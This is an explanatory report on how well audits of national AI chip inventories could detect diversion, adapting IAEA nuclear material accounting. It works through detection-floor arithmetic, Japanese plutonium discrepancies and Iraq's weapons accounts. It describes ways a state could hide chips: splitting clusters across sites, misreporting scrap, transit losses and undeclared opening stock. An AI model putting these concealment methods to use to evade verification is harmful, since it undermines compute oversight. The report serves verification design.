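# Accounting uncertainty in national AI chip inventories and the smallest detectable diversion

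## National chip inventories and why anyone would audit them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A national inventory is a country's statement of how many AI chips it has, what types they are, where they are, and who holds them. Several proposals for international limits on AI computing power depend on such inventories, because rules on how chips may be used are hard to enforce on chips that nobody knows about. The proposals also depend on someone else checking the inventory, because the country that draws it up has a motive to leave chips out.

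The check would rely on records that chip plants, shippers, customs offices and data centers keep separately, at different times and for different purposes. Their totals can disagree even when everyone is honest, and that disagreement can hide a small enough removal. The question is therefore how many chips could be missing before the accounts would show it.

### From the chip plant to the data center

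Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates almost all of the advanced logic circuits on silicon wafers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic. A packaging plant, usually also TSMC's, joins the logic and memory into one unit. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the tested units in servers, which go directly or through distributors to the cloud companies, AI developers and universities that install them in data centers.

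Very few companies carry out the early steps of this chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think there are few enough that monitors could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of exporting states) has between 6 and 59 worldwide. Most of the opportunities to lose track of a chip come after packaging, when chips spread out among server makers, distributors, resellers and thousands of possible buyers.

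Chips also differ so much in computing power that a bare count can mislead. The usual remedy is to measure capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

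The H100-equivalent is an imperfect unit because it is based on specifications on paper, and real performance also depends on factors such as a chip's memory. Definitions also vary, with some proposals comparing 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones, although Epoch AI notes that the choice rarely changes the ratio much. A bigger problem for auditors is that inspectors count physical chips, not H100-equivalents. A shortfall of 1,000 H100-equivalents means 1,000 missing chips if they are H100s but only about 435 if they are TPUv7s, so anyone who knows a country's total capacity but not its mix of chips does not know how many chips to look for.

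### Agreements that would need a count

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training above a set amount of computation and put every cluster of more than 16 H100e into a declared, monitored facility. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of those chips, listing their locations, types, quantities and (where available) serial numbers, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states whose AI regulation an international agency has certified could import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a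 registry of uniquely numbered chips, then add chain-of-custody rules and random audits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, seven of which include a registry of chip locations.

None of this is law, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their version did not exist when they wrote it. Their reasons for wanting an inventory are still relevant to any weaker agreement. They argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough because the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips.

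They also answer the objection that there is little need to hunt for old chips because new production will soon far outnumber them. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. That seems right, at least where a violation needs some fixed amount of computing power, and it makes the auditor's job harder as inventories grow. An inventory that is accurate to one percent leaves 10,000 chips in doubt when a country holds a million, and 100,000 when it holds ten million.

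### Why count chips when one could look for buildings

Satellites can see large data centers, which are hot and use a lot of power, but small clusters are hard to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why anyone would also check chips' serial numbers, and it is based mostly on this difficulty.

Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 H100s. They would be conspicuous in one building, but a state could split them among twenty sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and the world already has some 500 data centers with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think that a state that had the chips could probably hide each such cluster. Cooling equipment might give a site away, but some capable chips are air-cooled,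 and a determined government could disguise much of the difference in cooling equipment. Hiding clusters also gets easier every year, since chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did a year earlier.

Other estimates of what observers can detect from outside fall in a similar range. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. These are all judgments, and nobody has hidden a cluster on purpose and published how long the search took. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle run 100,000 H100e on the seabed under demanding conditions,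 but that an ordinary industrial building would be a much easier hiding place, since equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments and staff could come and go without attracting attention.

There is some evidence that tracing ownership accounts for more chips than locating the facilities that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the facilities that house 15 percent of a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. When Epoch AI traced ownership instead, it could name the company behind 15.7 million of them, more than three quarters. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of tracing ownership, because the facility search covered only large buildings and knowing who owns a chip is much less informative than knowing where it is.

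Scher and Thiergart add two shorter arguments. The first is that the agreement regulates chips, not data centers in general. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI, so a regime that inspected every medium-sized data center would spend most of its time in buildings that are irrelevant to the agreement, some of which hold government secrets. The second is that the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chips, and watching those is easier than searching a continent.

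The argument from small clusters depends on distributed training, which means training one model across many distant sites without losing too much efficiency. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become feasible for a state willing to pay a premium, but they say it is unclear whether the field will eventually succeed. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume it as one of several deliberately pessimistic premises. If large training runs had to happen at one site, finding those sites might be enough. Chip tracking alone also doesn't cover chips bought before the tracking began or chips made in a plant that monitors cannot enter. Scher and Thiergart recommend using both methods and relying more on chip tracking, which seems reasonable.

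### Diversion

Diversion means moving chips out of the declared, monitored stock or supply chain to an undeclared use or place. An operator could also break an agreement without diverting chips, by running a forbidden job in a declared data center. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate these problems. Inspectors must establish what known data centers are doing and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Counting chips helps detect hidden hardware but gives almost no information about what declared chips are running.

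Chips can go astray in three ways, and the accounts respond differently to each.

Chips that were declared and physically present can later go missing. For instance, an operator might report working chips as scrapped and sell them, which is why, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. A physical count can reveal this kind of loss if it is accurate enough and inspectors check that the chips present are the ones on the register.

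Chips are **lost in transit** when the seller records a shipment but the chips do not reach the place where the buyer was supposed to install them. The sender's records then don't match the receiver's. This already happens to chips under American export controls. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, maps routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including transshipment through Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's reporting, as summarized in Epoch AI's analysis of chip smuggling, suggests that the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia. An outsider cannot tell from that gap alone whether the chips never arrived, left later, or are waiting in a warehouse.

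A country can hide chips by never declaring them. If it holds 100,000 chips when the agreement begins but declares only 90,000, inspectors will count 90,000 and their count will match the register. More careful counting won't reveal the other 10,000, because the opening figure left them out. Only a record from outside the country's own books can contradict that figure, such as a manufacturer's ledger of past sales. Scher and colleagues therefore want chipmakers' and server vendors' sales records for the previous few years, though chips from an undeclared plant would not appear in them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip is tracked from then on, finding hidden stock is a one-time problem at the start of the agreement.

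A discrepancy does not prove any of these, because it can also come from ordinary errors, such as a clerk entering a shipment twice or a technician throwing away a dead board without telling anyone. Accounting can establish that a gap is larger than such errors would normally produce, but finding the cause takes an investigation.

### Who is doing the counting

Three kinds of observer differ widely in how large a gap must be before they notice it.

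Outside analysts work from public information. Epoch AI's database relies on company earnings, analysts' estimates, prices and media reports because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. A central estimate of one million chips would therefore have a range of roughly 670,000 to 1.5 million, too wide to reveal that a hundred thousand were missing. The database also aims to count chips on delivery, which may be well before anyone switches them on, and does not explicitly deduct retired chips. Estimating a single country's stock is harder still. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its title question as unanswered and approaches it both by adding up every chip China could have obtained and by working backwards from what its AI models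 need.

A manufacturer, or a government with access to manufacturers' records, can count chips from invoices, which is much more reliable than inferring the number from revenue. But it loses track of chips after the first sale. A distributor may resell them, or a cloud company may move its servers abroad, and the manufacturer's records will still list the original customer. This observer is therefore less certain about where the chips are now than about how many exist. The uncertainty also varies by country, because the US government can ask Nvidia for its records but cannot expect the same from a Chinese chipmaker.

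An inspectorate can enter buildings, check the servers' serial numbers against the register, seal rooms, install cameras and return for later visits. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would also get 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and could observe it. Harack and colleagues call this cooperative verification, because it needs the inspected state's consent, and contrast it with unilateral methods such as satellite imagery and espionage. For the declared stock, the remaining errors come from miscounts, unvisited sites and chips moved between visits, and could be very small. But inspectors have access only to places that the state has declared or that they have been given cause to search, so they might count the chips in a hundred data centers almost exactly and not know that another data center exists.

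A figure from one of these observers should not be applied to another. Nearly all published numbers on national chip stocks come from outside analysts, and their wide intervals reflect what can be known without on-site access. Inspectors with a register might be less uncertain, but no such inspectorate exists yet, and today's estimates should not be treated as if they had its precision. Inspectors of nuclear plants have had this kind of access for decades. They compare the stock that a plant's records imply with the stock they find, and they call the difference material unaccounted for.

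## How nuclear inspectors account for missing material

All but ten of the world's countries have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. They may still run reactors and fuel plants, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the uranium and plutonium in them do not end up in bombs. The core of its method is largely bookkeeping (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors regularly visit the declared sites to test those accounts.

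### Closing the balance

The latest edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary*, IAEA (2022), defines the terms used in this accounting. Every plant consists of one or more **material balance areas**. An area can be a whole plant or a single process step, as long as someone can measure everything that enters or leaves it and, when necessary, everything inside it. Smaller areas make it easier to tell where material went missing, but each extra boundary needs its own measurements.

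The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, which means finding all the material in the area and either measuring it or estimating it from measurements. The time between two inventories, often about a year, is the **material balance period**. At the end of it the operator calculates the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount of material the area should contain.

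Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 120 kg of plutonium. It receives 900 kg, ships 860 kg in finished fuel and throws away 5 kg in waste, so it should have 155 kg left. The staff find 153.8 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.2 kg. If they had found 156 kg, the MUF would have been −1 kg, an apparent gain.

The closing inventory of one period is also the opening inventory of the next, which helps to separate some kinds of error from real losses. If staff overlook 1 kg of powder in this year's inventory and find it in next year's, this year's MUF will be 1 kg too high and next year's 1 kg too low, so the two errors cancel. The loss of a stolen kilogram is not offset the next year, but neither is the error from a scale that reads slightly high every time it weighs incoming material, which adds to the MUF year after year.

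Inspectors therefore also track the cumulative MUF over several periods. In *Data*, its summary of Japan's plutonium stocks in 2004, the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC warns that the MUF could be too small for a bomb in any single year but add up to enough for one over several years.

Material can also go missing between two areas. If a shipper records 100 kg of uranium in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the **shipper/receiver difference** is 5 kg. In its report to the IAEA, the country lists this difference on a separate line and adjusts the book inventory for it before calculating the MUF, so a loss in transit doesn't appear as a loss inside the receiving plant. The agency also matches each reported shipment against the receiver's report, including across borders, and sends countries the results twice a year.

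### How much matters, and how soon

The importance of 1.2 kg of plutonium depends on how much a bomb needs. The IAEA defines a **significant quantity** as the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it is useful in a bomb, it is the amount that contains 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material unavoidably lost during manufacturing and are not critical masses.

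Some critics think these thresholds are much too high. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, repeat their earlier argument that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be about one-eighth as large. That would lower the plutonium threshold to roughly 1 kg, below the fuel plant's 1.2 kg.

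The choice of threshold affects how inspectors plan their work. At a given plant, they aim to do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during the balance period. A diverter could remove that amount at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or in many small portions, which it calls protracted diversion. An annual inventory may reveal either, but if someone took 8 kg in January, a count in December might come too late to respond.

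The agency therefore estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that it has already built and tested everything else it needs:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Their oxides and other unirradiated compounds, including scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
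| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment, and thorium | 3 to 12 months |

The IAEA turned these estimates into fixed timeliness goals in the 2001 edition of its glossary. It aimed to detect an abrupt diversion within one month for material that could go into a bomb without further enrichment or irradiation, within three months if that material was in irradiated fuel, and within a year for everything else. The goals could be longer for countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared activities. A country that diverted plutonium metal might finish the bomb's metal parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline. The 2022 edition defines detection time without these fixed periods, and the agency now sets its targets country by country.

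Inspectors have not always met their goals. FDD (2017), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that in 2000 the agency evaluated 276 facilities with the kinds of material most useful for weapons. The agency fully met its quantity goal at 88 percent of them and its timeliness goal at 85 percent. At the time, meeting a goal meant completing the required checks and resolving any anomaly of one significant quantity or more. The percentages therefore measure how much of the planned work inspectors finished, not the odds of catching a theft.

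### Why a plant that handles powder never balances

The IAEA calls a plant that processes liquids, powders or gases a bulk handling facility. Such a plant will almost never report a MUF of exactly zero, even if all its staff are honest. Its operators have to infer the amount of plutonium in a tank from the volume of liquid and the concentration in a small sample, and both measurements have errors. Some material also clings to pipes and equipment or leaves in waste, where it is hard to measure.

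How accurately an operator can close the balance depends on the type of plant. Based on experience up to the 1970s, the IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5 percent at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, and 1 percent at one that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. At a large plant, 1 percent can be a lot of plutonium. The IAEA expects 4 percent for separate stores of scrap and 25 percent for waste.

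The IAEA combines the measurement errors in all four parts of the balance into one figure, the standard error of the MUF, or sigma. It then checks whether sigma could plausibly explain the MUF. The smallest removal this test can detect depends on sigma and on how many false alarms the agency will tolerate. Sigma does not include other mistakes, such as a clerk copying a number incorrectly.

A diverter can exploit this uncertainty or try to keep the missing material out of the MUF. The table shows what the accounts would contain, in kilograms, if someone took 8 kg of plutonium from the fuel plant described above.

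| What happens | Book inventory | Reported closing inventory | MUF | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversion | 155.0 | 153.8 | 1.2 | |
| Diverter takes 8 kg and leaves the records alone | 155.0 | 145.8 | 9.2 | A MUF too large for measurement error to explain |
| Diverter takes 8 kg and overstates the closing inventory | 155.0 | 153.8 | 1.2 | Inspectors measuring the containers themselves |
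| Diverter takes 8 kg and overstates the waste by 8 kg | 147.0 | 145.8 | 1.2 | Inspectors measuring the waste |

Diversion changes the material unaccounted for (MUF) only if the diverter leaves the records alone. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF", and it works best at plants with large inventories or poor measurements, where an extra 8 kg of missing material would not stand out. Falsifying the records can make the balance look normal, so inspectors measure a sample of the containers, compare the results with the operator's figures, and use the differences to calculate their own MUF.

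### Sealed items

Accounting is much simpler at item facilities, where the material stays in separate, intact objects. These include stores of reactor fuel and most reactors. Operators and inspectors can count the fuel assemblies and read their identification numbers. The contents of each assembly stay as recorded unless someone breaks it open or they change in a known way, such as by radioactive decay. The MUF should therefore be zero. The IAEA does not apply its statistical test of the MUF at these facilities and wants an explanation for any nonzero figure, however small.

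If an operator lists 400 containers and inspectors find 399, measurement error cannot explain the difference. A clerk may have recorded a shipment late, entered one container under two names, or overlooked a transfer to the next building. The IAEA treats the mismatch as a discrepancy and looks for an innocent explanation. It can compare the operator's records with shipping documents, the country's reports and what inspectors saw. If the records were wrong, the country files a correction that identifies the original entry. If the material is lost and the amount exceeds a set limit, the country must send a special report.

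An unexplained discrepancy may lead the IAEA to conclude that declared material is missing. In its 2001 glossary, the agency classed any discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly, its term for something that might result from diversion. The 2022 edition refers to "a significant inventory difference" without giving a number. If the country's explanations are inadequate, the agency can request a special inspection, which may include places that routine inspections do not cover.

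Even if inspectors find all 400 containers, some could be empty or contain something else. Inspectors use seals to show whether anyone has opened a container, and radiation detectors to check the contents. At spent fuel pools, they can look for the faint blue glow that irradiated fuel produces in water, which helps distinguish it from a dummy. A country could also borrow material from one plant to fill a gap at another during an inspection, so inspectors sometimes visit several plants at once.

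Inspectors seldom need to open every container. They check a random sample, and its size depends on how many containers a thief would have had to tamper with. Suppose each of the 400 containers holds 2 kg of plutonium. Anyone who wanted 8 kg would have to empty at least four. The IAEA's formula for the number of containers to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, D is the smallest number that a thief must tamper with, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the agency will accept. With 400 containers, four of them empty, inspectors need to check 176 for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. For a 50 percent chance, 64 are enough. The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize a tampered container when they check it. A thief who took 100 grams from each of 80 containers would leave many more to find, but inspectors would need precise measurements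 to notice that anything was wrong with them.

### Plutonium that went missing on paper

Japan has had two of the best-known discrepancies, both at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, and both larger than a significant quantity.

In May 1994, Japanese officials confirmed that 70 kg (154 pounds) of unaccounted-for plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium, on a fuel production line. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in an anti-nuclear newsletter, quotes a spokesman for the operator as saying that it had never expected so much to remain stuck there. While the plutonium was spread through the equipment as dust, no one could have told from the books alone whether 70 kg was stuck in the glove boxes, or 62 kg was stuck and 8 kg had been stolen.

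The second gap opened more slowly, at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which had been extracting plutonium from spent fuel since 1977. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the total was 206 kg lower than it should have been, but denied that anyone had illicitly removed plutonium (*Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, The Japan Times, 2003). The missing amount was about 26 significant quantities, or 3 percent of the expected total.

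The IAEA acknowledged that the plant had not adequately measured the nuclear material it sent to waste storage. Recording too little material in the waste makes Y too small in the balance equation, so the books still list plutonium that has left with the waste. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks, and it expected the corrected amounts to fit its own independent data. Its director general said he remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

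About two months later, the science ministry reduced the gap to 59 kg and blamed a computational error for the original figure. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the plant had extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium by then. The error accounted for 147 of the 206 kg originally reported missing. Sigma does not include mistakes of this kind, and better scales would not have prevented it.

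The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities but only about 0.9 percent of the total, which is close to the standard error the IAEA expects in a single balance at a reprocessing plant. Over 25 years, however, random errors should largely have cancelled out, so a gap of this size is more likely to come from repeated errors in the same direction, such as undermeasuring waste. The revised figure came seven years after the agreement on waste sampling, and by then the ministry had only reduced the gap.

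At the THORP reprocessing plant in northern England, the missing material had physically left the process. Dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe for months onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell before the operator found it in April 2005. A gap in the plant's accounts helped prompt the search, and the operator found the leak with a camera. The accounts had correctly shown that material was missing, but they could not distinguish a leak from a theft.

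The largest known differences come from weapons programs. The US Department of Energy's history of American plutonium production reports a difference of several tons, accumulated over decades, between the plutonium on the books and the plutonium in stock. It attributes this mostly to poor early estimates of how much plutonium reactors had made, imprecise measurement of waste, and material stuck in equipment. No single search could explain such a difference, because many of the original measurements were inaccurate and nobody can repeat them.

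None of these cases is known to have involved diversion. This offers limited reassurance, because a successful diversion hidden in MUF would also look like an unexplained gap that officials attribute to measurement error.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq is the hardest case because its accounts led people both to underestimate and to overestimate what it had. It was under IAEA safeguards before the 1991 Gulf War, and Baker reports that it nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Safeguards then concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The failure in Iraq persuaded governments to strengthen the system considerably, and Baker knows of no major failure where the strengthened version is in force.

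After the war, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to find and eliminate its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. They drew up material balances for these too. What Iraq had made or imported, minus what it had used or destroyed, should have equaled what was left. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present and without keeping adequate records. It could not prove how much it had destroyed, so the balances still included large quantities of weapons that no longer existed.

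By early 2003 the American and British governments were citing these gaps as evidence of hidden stockpiles. But in February Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council that nobody should jump to the conclusion that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he could not exclude it. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following month. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found some old munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

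Inferring a hidden stockpile from the gap was reasonable but wrong. Iraq had lied to inspectors before, and a government hiding weapons would also have claimed to have destroyed them without keeping records. Counting what remained more carefully could not have resolved the question, because the uncertainty was about how much Iraq had destroyed.

Iraq destroyed its weapons first and had to account for them afterwards. The IAEA's rules for nuclear material reduce this problem by making it hard to write material off on the operator's word alone. An operator who discards material must measure it, or estimate it from measurements, and record the amount as a decrease. If a country says material is used up or beyond recovery, safeguards on it end only once the IAEA has determined that this is true.

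## From accounting error to the smallest detectable diversion

Even an honest country's accounts will rarely balance exactly, so inspectors need a rule for how large a shortfall they will tolerate. The same rule determines how much a dishonest country can divert with little risk of detection. Calculating that amount requires only one number from the accounts, the standard error of the balance (sigma).

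### Where to set the alarm

If nobody has diverted anything, the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory comes entirely from errors. If inspectors could repeat the accounting many times, the differences would scatter around zero, and sigma measures how widely. The usual reason for treating this scatter as a normal, bell-shaped distribution is that a balance adds and subtracts many separate measurements, and sums of many errors tend toward that shape (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015, *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*).

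In a normal distribution, 5 percent of results are more than 1.645 sigma above the average. If inspectors raise the alarm whenever the shortfall exceeds 1.645 sigma, an honest country will trigger it in one balance out of 20.

Now suppose the country has removed D chips and left the records alone. The errors scatter as before, but around D instead of zero. If D is 1.645 sigma, half of the possible results are above the alarm threshold, so the inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing. For a 95 percent chance, D has to be another 1.645 sigma higher, so that only the lowest 5 percent of results fall below the threshold. The smallest detectable diversion, or detection floor, is therefore

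D = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Other choices of false-alarm rate and detection probability give other multiples of sigma:

| False alarms per honest balance | Chance of detection | Alarm threshold | Smallest detectable diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 0.84σ | 2.49σ |
| 5% | 50% | 1.645σ | 1.645σ |
| 5% | 90% | 1.645σ | 2.93σ |
| 5% | 95% | 1.645σ | 3.29σ |
| 1% | 95% | 2.33σ | 3.97σ |
| 0.1% | 95% | 3.09σ | 4.74σ |

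The 5 percent false-alarm rate has no mathematical basis. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, traces the nuclear inspectors' guidelines (a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 90 to 95 percent detection) to an IAEA advisory group in the 1970s. He thinks they are too lax, and that people who accept strict airport security would also accept more false alarms about plutonium. Judging by the table, though, four times as many false alarms would lower the floor by only about a quarter, whereas halving sigma would halve it.

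A diversion below the floor can still set off the alarm. The chance is 26 percent for a diversion of one sigma, which might be enough to deter a government with a lot to lose.

### Reading the floor from a published interval

Analysts who estimate chip stocks seldom publish a sigma, but they often publish a 90 percent interval, a range they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure. If their errors are roughly normal, the interval extends 1.645 sigma to either side of the central estimate, so its full width is 3.29 sigma, the same as the detection floor. The two match because the interval leaves out 5 percent at each end, and the test allows 5 percent for false alarms and 5 percent for missed diversions.

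If an analyst estimates that a country has between 950,000 and 1,050,000 chips, the floor on detectable diversion is 100,000 chips. Inspectors who could count every chip should raise the alarm if they found fewer than 950,000. If their count also had errors, the floor would be higher. If the analyst was overconfident and published too narrow an interval, the calculated floor would be too low.

This shortcut is less reliable when the interval is lopsided. An analyst who has to guess at prices or market shares may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and doubling a number moves it further than halving it does. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The top of that range is 940,000 above the median, and the bottom is 370,000 below it. If this were the estimate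 of a declared stock, the shortcut would put the smallest detectable diversion at 1.31 million H100e, the width of the interval. That is about twice the median, so taken literally it would mean that inspectors might not notice if the entire stock disappeared.

For such intervals it makes more sense to work with ratios. When errors are about equally large as factors in both directions (here 2.3 and 2.4), a removal reaches the floor if it shrinks the stock by the same factor that separates the two ends of the interval. The smallest detectable share of the stock is then

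1 − (low end ÷ high end)

For the smuggling interval, that ratio is 82 percent. The choice of method matters much less for narrow intervals. ChinaTalk puts China's legal purchases of foreign chips at 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. The width of that range gives a floor of 175,000, while the ratio method, applied to the central estimate of 460,000, gives about 141,000.

### Thirty bombs' worth of plutonium

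For large nuclear plants, the formula puts the floor far above one significant quantity of plutonium, which is 8 kg. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant will be able to separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year once it operates, according to *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials*. At the 1 percent standard error that the IAEA expects of reprocessing plants, sigma for a year's balance would be 80 kg and the floor would be 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

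Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published this calculation in 1990. Lyman reports his result as 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. The IAEA had used the same formula, acknowledged that it could not detect the loss of one significant quantity at such plants, and adopted a relaxed goal based on what accounting could detect. By 1991 it had dropped that goal from its criteria. Some people saw the change as an attempt to raise standards, but Lyman suggests it could also be a way of hiding how little the method could detect.

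Burr and colleagues assume a smaller measurement error, 0.3 percent. At a plant of the same size, this makes sigma 24 kg and the smallest detectable diversion 79 kg (they give 92 kg, but 3.3 × 24 is 79). That is still about ten significant quantities. An annual balance could detect the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) only if the error were no more than about 0.03 percent.

Diversion is harder to detect at a larger nuclear plant. Measurement error is a percentage of throughput, so it grows with the plant, but the amount of material needed for a bomb stays the same.

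### A country with a million chips

The same arithmetic works for chips. A hypothetical country records 600,000 AI chips at the start of the year and a million at the end. The error rates below are also invented.

| Line of the balance | Chips | Error | Error in chips | Share of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 600,000 | 2% | 12,000 | 60% |
| + Production | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 2% |
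| + Imports | 250,000 | 3% | 7,500 | 23% |
| − Exports | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | under 1% |
| − Scrap | 30,000 | 20% | 6,000 | 15% |
| Book inventory | 1,000,000 | | | |

Assume that inspectors then count every chip in the country without a mistake. This assumption is optimistic, but more plausible than it would be for plutonium powder, because chips are separate objects.

If the errors in the five lines are independent, some will push the balance up and others down, so they partly cancel. The way to combine them is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root:

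σ = √(12,000² + 2,000² + 7,500² + 1,000² + 6,000²) ≈ 15,500

The inspectors would raise the alarm at a shortfall of about 25,600 chips, and the smallest detectable diversion would be about 51,000 chips, or 5 percent of the stock.

Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones. If the country's production records were perfect, the floor would fall by less than 500 chips. Far fewer chips are scrapped than produced, but scrap contributes three times as large an error because its records are so poor. Scrap was also hard to account for at Tokai, where press reports in the 1990s put the amount of plutonium in the site's fuel scrap at 100 to 150 kg. Detectors could measure the most contaminated scrap only to within 10 to 50 percent. Lyman calculates that even at 10 percent, the floor for 150 kg of plutonium in scrap would be more than six significant quantities.

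### Errors that do not cancel

If all five errors push the balance in the same direction, they don't cancel out. Sigma is then their simple sum, 28,500 chips, and the floor rises to about 94,000.

This worst case requires the books to overstate opening stock, production and imports while understating exports and scrap. A consistent counting bias would not necessarily produce that pattern. If clerks overcounted on every line, the extra exports and scrap would partly offset the extra stock, production and imports, and sigma would be 14,500, slightly less than if the errors were independent.

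Inspectors therefore need to know how the errors are related, as well as how large they are. Suppose they assume the errors are independent and set the alarm at 25,600 chips, but the errors all go in the same direction. An honest country would then set off the alarm about 18 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

The same issue arises within each line. Safeguards statisticians divide measurement error into a random part, which differs from one measurement to the next, and a systematic part, which is the same every time. Suppose the invented country's 250,000 imported chips arrive in 1,000 shipments of 250. If each shipment's record has an independent error of 3 percent, or 7.5 chips, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by only about 240 chips. A 3 percent error in the total, or 7,500 chips, has to come from something that affects many shipments at once, such as a customs code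 that also covers ordinary graphics cards.

More data therefore reduces random error but does little to reduce systematic error. When plutonium dust built up in the glove boxes at Tokai, the operator worked with American experts to build a detector that could measure it in place. But biases in the measurements contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kg of the 69 kg then missing. Lyman writes that from these measurements alone, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and measure the plutonium directly. The operator refused until the dispute became public. The cleanup and new equipment eventually cost $100 million.

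### Taking a little every year

If inspectors counted the stock perfectly at the end of the first year, their count would become the second year's opening stock and remove the largest error in the invented country's balance. If production, imports, exports and scrap stay the same, and their errors are independent, sigma falls to about 9,900 chips and the floor to about 32,400.

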